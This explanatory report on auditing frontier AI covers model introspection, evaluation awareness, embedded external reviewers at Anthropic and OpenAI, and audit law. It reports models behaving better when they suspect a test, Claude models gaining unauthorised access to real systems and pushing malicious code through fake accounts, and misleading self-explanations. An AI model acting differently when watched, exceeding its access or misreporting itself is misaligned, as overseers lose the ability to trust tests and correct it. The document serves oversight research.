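Models readily answer an auditor's questions about their internal state, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this apparent introspection is often an illusion. To check a model's report against a known answer, the researchers added the activation pattern for a concept to the model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. They found that models can answer accurately in some circumstances.

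*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. Suppose researchers inject the concept "ocean":

- *Accuracy*: the model reports the injected state correctly, and reports nothing unusual when there was no injection.
- *Grounding*: a different internal state would have produced a different report.
- *Internality*: the model did not infer the state from its own earlier output, for example after noticing that it kept writing about the sea.
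- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in this state. The injection did not just make the word "ocean" more likely to come out.

In the study's own task, the researchers changed the model's activations at one position or none, while keeping the visible text the same. The model then had to report whether there was a change and, if so, where. The results supported the view that, before answering, the model processes information about its internal state and regulates how it expresses that information.

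*Latent Introspection* (2026) draws a more modest conclusion from a different test, in which the researchers injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They measured how much the model's responses revealed about the concept:

I(C; R) = H(C) − H(C | R)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the concept before seeing the response R, and H(C | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With nine equally likely concepts, perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The researchers measured between 0.52 and 1.66 bits across 24 conditions, so the responses carried some, but not all, of the information needed to identify the concept.

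A vague signal that something was unusual could explain why the model said "yes" when asked about an injection, but could not identify the concept. The researchers propose that the injected pattern persists and later stages of the computation read it, which would not require the model to have a separate ability to monitor its own states.

Accuracy matters more to an auditor than which explanation is right, and accuracy on injected concepts may not carry over to audit questions. A model that can identify "ocean" after an injection may still be unable to explain why it recommended a loan. Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to the loan case, training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. A model with privileged access to its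 own workings should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

When the models were trained to give free-form explanations, their explanations helped weak models predict the explained model's behavior but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong. Larger models may have some privileged access, but earlier studies disagree about this. Until someone has tested a model's self-reports on the kind of question at issue, an auditor should use them as suggestions for experiments. The *Pando* results on misleading explanations also imply this.

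### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use, since a model that behaves well because of this recognition could behave worse once deployed.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on pre-release tests of AI models. In 96 per cent of cases, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

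Suppose an auditor sees no misconduct in 1,000 runs and wants to know how common misconduct could be when the model doesn't suspect a test. If misconduct occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n runs is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate. If all 1,000 runs are informative, that rate is 0.3 per cent. If the model considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test, only 40 bear directly on the question, and the rate rises to 7.2 per cent. The other 960 may still be informative, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, and may behave no differently even if it does believe it. More runs of the same test would lower this limit slowly, since only four in every hundred would count. Those four may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test without writing so.

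In a 2025 study of OpenAI models, researchers edited the models' written reasoning to measure its effect on behaviour. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* reports that removing statements of awareness of being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, while adding them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Training against covert actions had made the models mention tests more often, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the test.

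The same dispute arose over the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the test, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of a problem even when the model writes that the situation is simulated, because it may write the same thing when the situation is real.

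### Suspicion that the model does not voice

Internal measurements can show signs of test awareness that a model's text leaves out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary users' prompts. In every model, the probe at the best layer had a more than 70 per cent chance of scoring a random benchmark question above a random user prompt, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The strength of the internal signal did not reliably predict whether a model would mention a test. But steering along the probe's direction changed how often several models mentioned one, so the signal was more than a by-product. Šekrst and Geld's doubt about benchmark formatting still applies to this signal.

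Anthropic uses internal readouts in its own audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the awareness to something the model chose or did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the company's report on Mythos 5.2:

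| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Anthropic's 43 per cent does not conflict with AISI's 96 per cent, because the tests were different and Anthropic counts awareness only when it is linked to a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because if awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, a reader needs to know whether the model would have acted worse without it.

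To find out, researchers can use steering to suppress the internal signal of awareness, then repeat the test and compare the rates of misconduct. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to do the same. They would also need a control, such as steering by the same amount in a random direction, because any large change to the activations might damage the model's behaviour. Even with a good control, if the rates did not differ, researchers would not know whether they had suppressed all of the model's awareness or only the part that their probe could detect.

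## What outside reviewers can establish

Outsiders can examine a leading model's weights, internal transcripts or training records only if the developer gives them access. Everyone else relies on these reviewers' reports, and how reliable a report is depends on what the reviewers checked for themselves and what they accepted on the company's word. If a developer states that its monitors cover all internal use of a model, a reviewer who has only that statement can judge whether it is plausible and fits the rest of the document. To find out whether it is true, the reviewer could search the monitoring records and compare them with an independent count of the model's runs.

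### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors take less for granted and look at more of the company.

| Level | Access and assumptions | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
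| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same broad range of risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor does not have to assume that the company is honest | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

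An audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how far readers can trust its findings, whether good or bad. An AAL-4 audit could conclude that a company's systems are dangerous, and a favorable AAL-1 report might rest on documents the company chose. Below AAL-4, a company determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

To rule out deception, an auditor would probably need several of the tools from earlier sections at once: a log that the company cannot rewrite, a second record to test whether the log is complete, and proof of which model the company is running. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research on the two highest levels, and the leading developers to pilot them early. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, contributed to the paper. All three organisations review AI companies, so they have experience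 of such work and also stand to benefit from demand for it.

### Two reviews of one risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's case that its models pose little risk. The section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

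METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any passage. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

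Reviewers who see only the document, and not the underlying evidence, can find a gap in the argument or a conclusion that goes further than the evidence cited. They cannot check whether the document describes the evidence correctly or leaves out a test that went badly.

METR had a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and extensive other non-public data when it reviewed the section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning capability threshold.

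A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion while rejecting the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

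METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Someone who read only METR's conclusion would not know this.

### Reviewers inside the company

On 12 September 2026, a few weeks after the investigators published their report on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

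Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead study the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The update announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

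OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work with the company.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will look for signs that training rewarded such behaviour, that strong tests can bring it out, that it has happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would escape detection. Transluce is examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

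METR is studying OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the results. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample the relevant checkpoints and read transcripts from training and testing and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access and looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can therefore study a model that customers have never used and compare stages of its training. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a further test of its monitors, similar to one in a proposal METR published in October.

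The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be valuable, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a review written for the public.

| Reviewer and company | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
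| METR at Anthropic, misalignment section | The internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR at Anthropic, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |
| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Internal tools, with employee-like access | No veto, some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for four months | Can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
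| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents, for six weeks | Can ask for redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |

Outside reviewers have much less access at OpenAI than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. When Apollo is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI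 has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. But a worried employee may not speak if the company knows about the conversation. Interviews matter because staff can tell reviewers which records exist, and reviewers cannot ask for records they don't know about. The Hugging Face investigators initially lacked most of the relevant transcripts.

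Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has some merit because a formal statement commits the company, unlike an informal remark. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### What the company can remove

METR published a detailed assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), alongside its review of Anthropic's section on automated research. Anthropic redacted from the assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could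 not discuss.

That table helps readers see where they have to trust METR. It cannot replace the evidence, particularly because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have weighed it differently, and nobody outside can check. This was much less of a problem for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions except where the text noted it.

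Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of a review. Without this right, a reader cannot distinguish a reviewer who found nothing from one who could not say what they found. Some details of a model's training or security could do harm if published, so Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, went too far when he told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But the lawyer Lilian Edwards is probably right to expect companies to redact for political and commercial reasons as well as technical ones.

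The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on such a model, and under these terms Transluce could not publish what it found in a similar one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and could act on a warning that the public never sees. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions.

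### From a clean review to low risk

A bank choosing a base model for BankGPT might read that independent reviewers found no serious problem and conclude that the risk is low. Written out, the argument has more steps:

1. If the model had a serious problem, the material that the reviewers examined would contain signs of it.
2. The reviewers would have recognised those signs.
3. They would have reported the problem, and the report would have reached the public.
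4. The reviewers examined the model and safeguards that the company is using now.
5. The reviewers reported no serious problem.
6. Therefore, there is probably no serious problem, and the risk is low.

Premise 1 depends on what access the reviewers have. It is weakest when the company writes or selects everything they see, because staff can leave out warning signs they don't know about.

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January. A reviewer who had read only the July account would have had no reason to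 suspect it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

Premise 2 fails if the reviewers' methods miss the problem, as often happened when auditors looked for planted behaviours, or if the model behaves well because its inputs suggest a test. Embedding reviewers may also change how the model behaves. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically when the user was an employee of an AI lab. An evaluator who works at a company desk on a company account may have the same effect.

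The terms of publication affect premise 3. Even without a veto, a company can remove the evidence that would have persuaded readers to take a warning seriously, and reviewers may soften their wording to stay on good terms with the company. Premise 4 is often out of date by the time a review appears. For example, METR's verdict on automated research came out on 5 November but concerned the models of 15 July.

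Weaknesses in the first three premises multiply. Take some invented figures, and suppose that signs of a serious problem would appear in the reviewers' material 80 per cent of the time, that the reviewers would recognise them 60 per cent of the time, and that their finding would reach the public 90 per cent of the time. The chance that the public would hear of an existing problem is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

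Suppose also that the bank put the chance of such a problem at 10 per cent beforehand, and that reviewers never report a problem that isn't there. After a clean review, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.57) / (0.10 × 0.57 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. If the reviewers had only a document from the company, the first figure might be 20 per cent instead of 80. The public would then hear of an existing problem about 11 per cent of the time, and a clean review would lower the bank's estimate only from 10 to 9 per cent. Better detection methods would hardly help in that case, because the reviewers would still be looking at material without the signs.

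The last step, from "no serious problem" to "low risk", also needs support. A model with no serious fault today may still pose a risk if the company would respond badly to one that appeared later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover a company's safety decisions and security as well as its models.

### When the finished model is too late

Until recently, outside reviewers usually tested the final checkpoint of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might cause the most harm inside the company, for instance by corrupting its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment,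 so testing the model alone cannot reveal them.

Apollo Research argues that detecting a scheming model (one that hides its aims from its developer) requires skills that building models does not, though it grants that developers understand their own training runs far better than any outsider could. An outside organisation can gather those skills and use them at several companies. It can also read sensitive internal records and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible without exposing the details. The first benefit depends on other developers opening their training runs too, since a team that has seen only one company's runs has nothing to compare them with.

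Tests at release remain useful to customers, who use the released model. They also cost the developer less and reveal fewer secrets. But if the developer never plans to release a model, there may be no release test.

### Ties to the companies under review

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison on several grounds:

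- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.
- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars.
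- Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. The main donors behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but concedes that there is no proof.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

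METR's record partly answers the charge about independence, because it shows that METR does not simply approve whatever it receives. METR told Anthropic in public that a risk report did not support its own conclusion, and later that some models had plausibly crossed a threshold. But readers cannot tell from this record which criticisms METR softened or never pursued, and METR's investigators at OpenAI admitted that the need for future cooperation had affected some of their judgement calls.

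Having few staff limits outside reviewers less than it first appears to. A financial auditor doesn't need as many employees as its client, and investigators can have AI models do much of the reading, though the models will make errors. Six people can examine one question properly, but they cannot monitor a company of thousands. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in development, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands.

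Nobody has a good answer to the objection that outside reviewers lack authority. Voluntary access cannot give METR the power to compel anyone, and METR has said in the past that it does not claim to provide meaningful oversight. A reviewer can still be useful without that power. Anthropic found its fourth incident because its staff had to assemble transcripts for METR, and it did so before METR had read them.

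The ties extend beyond METR. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found that staff and money move between many of its members, the AI companies and a small circle of charities. Transluce, one of the organisations now working at OpenAI, discloses its funding in unusual detail. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that donations from OpenAI employees made up 6 per cent of its revenue in 2025 and donations from Anthropic employees 32 per cent, all without conditions. More than a third of its income therefore came from employees of companies it might evaluate. A sceptic could suspect bias in favour of OpenAI or, because the larger share came from employees of its main rival, against it.

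The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Stricter rules could close these gaps. OpenAI's terms already provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between industry and audit in either direction.

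Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators want the company to invite them back, an incentive that disclosure does not remove. Standard terms that stop companies from choosing the friendliest auditor would help, as would paying evaluators from a source the company does not control. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That would ease the staff shortage but also tie the evaluator to a joint venture with the company it evaluates.

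The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day the two companies announced this. The forum asks companies not to use evaluators that they have other significant commercial business with. It also asks them to embed several organisations with different expertise and let these explain publicly where they disagree, which would make it harder for one friendly reviewer to sway the overall assessment.

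Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also warns that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise their new friends. Edwards calls working inside a company a recipe for "cultural capture". Both concerns are reasonable, but the contact with staff that auditors need can also make them less independent. A partial remedy would be to limit how long any evaluator stays at one company and to have colleagues who never worked there check the conclusions.

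### Nothing settled to audit against

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet audit AI companies in this way for the risk of losing control of their systems. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' claims are mostly too vague for a reviewer to confirm or refute.

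OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to fund the work.

The standards now appearing, such as AEF-1, the forum's letter and the assurance levels, mostly govern how reviewers should work. A team could follow AEF-1 fully, examine a company at AAL-2, and still have no agreed limit against which to judge the chance that the company's models will deceive their monitors. Meanwhile, reviewers can verify narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or has monitoring records for the period it says it monitored.

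Cotra thinks outside investigators should for now behave more like scientists than auditors. They should form hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safety methods in enough detail to see whether they work. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster progress, could join the debate about standards. Anyone could also judge whether the investigators had done a good job, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring lenient investigators.

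Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, admits that the report fell short of this ideal because the team published its methods but not its prompts or code. The later redactions at Anthropic are a bigger obstacle. If companies remove most of the informative evidence, outside scientists cannot check the reviewers' judgement or use the results to build a standard.

### What the law requires

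California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. They do not have to hire an outside auditor, but they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to devise their own practices and publish the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to verify the claims. The report urges California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, since officials can check a company's claims only if someone has the skill and access to do it. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, the kind of move that worries Bak-Coleman.

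Illinois goes further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The group campaigns for AI legislation and advised on the wording of the Illinois bill. The Act also covers the auditor's access and how companies keep and publish the results. Each developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its framework, but the framework itself could be weak.

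California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. In Virginia, HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license such auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

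None of these measures would by itself give an auditor the access that METR has at Anthropic under an agreement between the two. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms. The most widely recognised American framework for managing AI risk, which NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. Illinois now requires developers to be audited, but the value of the audit will depend on how much the auditor can see and on standards that California's working groups have not yet written.
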